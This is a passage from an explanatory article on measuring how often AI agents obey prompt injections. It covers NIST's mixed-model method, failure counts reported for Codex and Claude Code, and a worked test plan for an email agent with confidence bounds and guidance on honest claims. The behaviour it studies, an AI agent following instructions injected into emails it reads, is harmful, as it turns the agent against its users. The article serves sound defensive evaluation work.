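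The second document, AI 800-3, is about statistical models. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much the items in a test differ as well as the average result. For an injection test, the simplest version would be

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $p_i$ is the failure rate in scenario $i$, $\beta$ sets the overall level, and $u_i$ makes a scenario harder or easier than usual. From the fitted model, a tester can estimate the failure rate over similar scenarios, its uncertainty, and how much of the variation comes from the scenarios. NIST tried this method on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks, and in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. ExecutiveGov notes that this advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly.

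The method suits Codex, which failed 42 or 137 times depending on the mode. It is of little use for Claude Code, which had no failures, because the best-fitting $\beta$ is then minus infinity and the data can't determine $\sigma$. In that case, the tester has to add a prior or go back to the exact bound.

International guidance covers less. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing, agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results from its best-practice document. It says many of the document's practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the additional problems agents raise. The UK AI Security Institute's optstop program helps testers decide when to stop testing, which covers only one item on the list. For now, a customer who wants the rest will usually have to ask the vendor for it.

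### A worked plan, from question to claim

Suppose a company wants to know how often its email agent would obey an injected instruction. No test can answer that for every possible injection, so the tester asks how often, on average, version 4.2 of the agent obeys an injection from a particular library on a single attempt. An outside red team wrote the library, which contains several thousand email scenarios and was finished in June.

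Before the first run, the tester writes down these rules:

1. Draw 300 scenarios from the library at random and run each once, with the product's normal settings and a new seed.
2. Accept the agent only if no run fails, and don't extend the test.
3. Replace any run that breaks before the agent reads the injection. Count a run that breaks later as a failure.
4. Have a program grade the tool calls, and have people check every run it flags.
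5. Publish the result either way.

The tester also checks the grader on 50 known failures in this agent's log format, and the grader catches all 50. During the test, four runs break early and the tester replaces them. None of the 300 valid runs fails.

With a perfect grader, the upper bound would be 0.99%. Allowing for the audit as before, with a sensitivity of at least 92.9% and the permitted error split equally, raises it to

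$$p_U = \frac{1-0.025^{1/300}}{0.025^{1/50}} = \frac{1.22\%}{0.929} = 1.32\%$$

To get below 1% with this audit, the tester would have needed 396 scenarios. The result supports this claim:

> On a single attempt, version 4.2 with its default safeguards follows on average at most 1.32% of the injections in the June library (95% confidence, based on no failures in 300 randomly drawn scenarios, each run once).

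It doesn't support this one:

> Our agent resists 99% of prompt injection attacks.

Changing 99% to 98.68% would correct the number, but the sentence would still claim more than the trials support. "Prompt injection attacks" includes kinds that the red team never put in the library, and a real attacker may try more than once. Even for injections from the library, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises to 12.4% if the attacker can repeat the same injection ten times.

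Now suppose the tester had drawn only 30 scenarios and run each ten times, again with no failures. The number of runs is the same, but the claim has to change:

> Version 4.2 with its default safeguards obeys on average at most 12.5% of the injections in the June library on a single attempt (95% confidence). It had no failures in 30 randomly drawn scenarios, each run ten times.

The tester could keep the 1.32% only by replacing "the injections in the June library" with "the injections in the 30 scenarios tested".

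| Upper bound on | 300 scenarios, one run each | 30 scenarios, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate in the scenarios tested | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| Average failure rate across the library | 1.32% | 12.5% |
| Attacker's success across the library, repeating one injection ten times | 12.4% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the 300-scenario design gives as tight a limit as the 30-scenario design, even though only the second tests ten repeats directly. A low average failure rate on single attempts also limits how often an injection can succeed at least once in ten attempts. Since the library already exists, the tester gains nothing from using only 30 scenarios unless each one takes a lot of work to set up. "0 failures in 300 runs" would describe both tests, so the headline should also give the number of scenarios.
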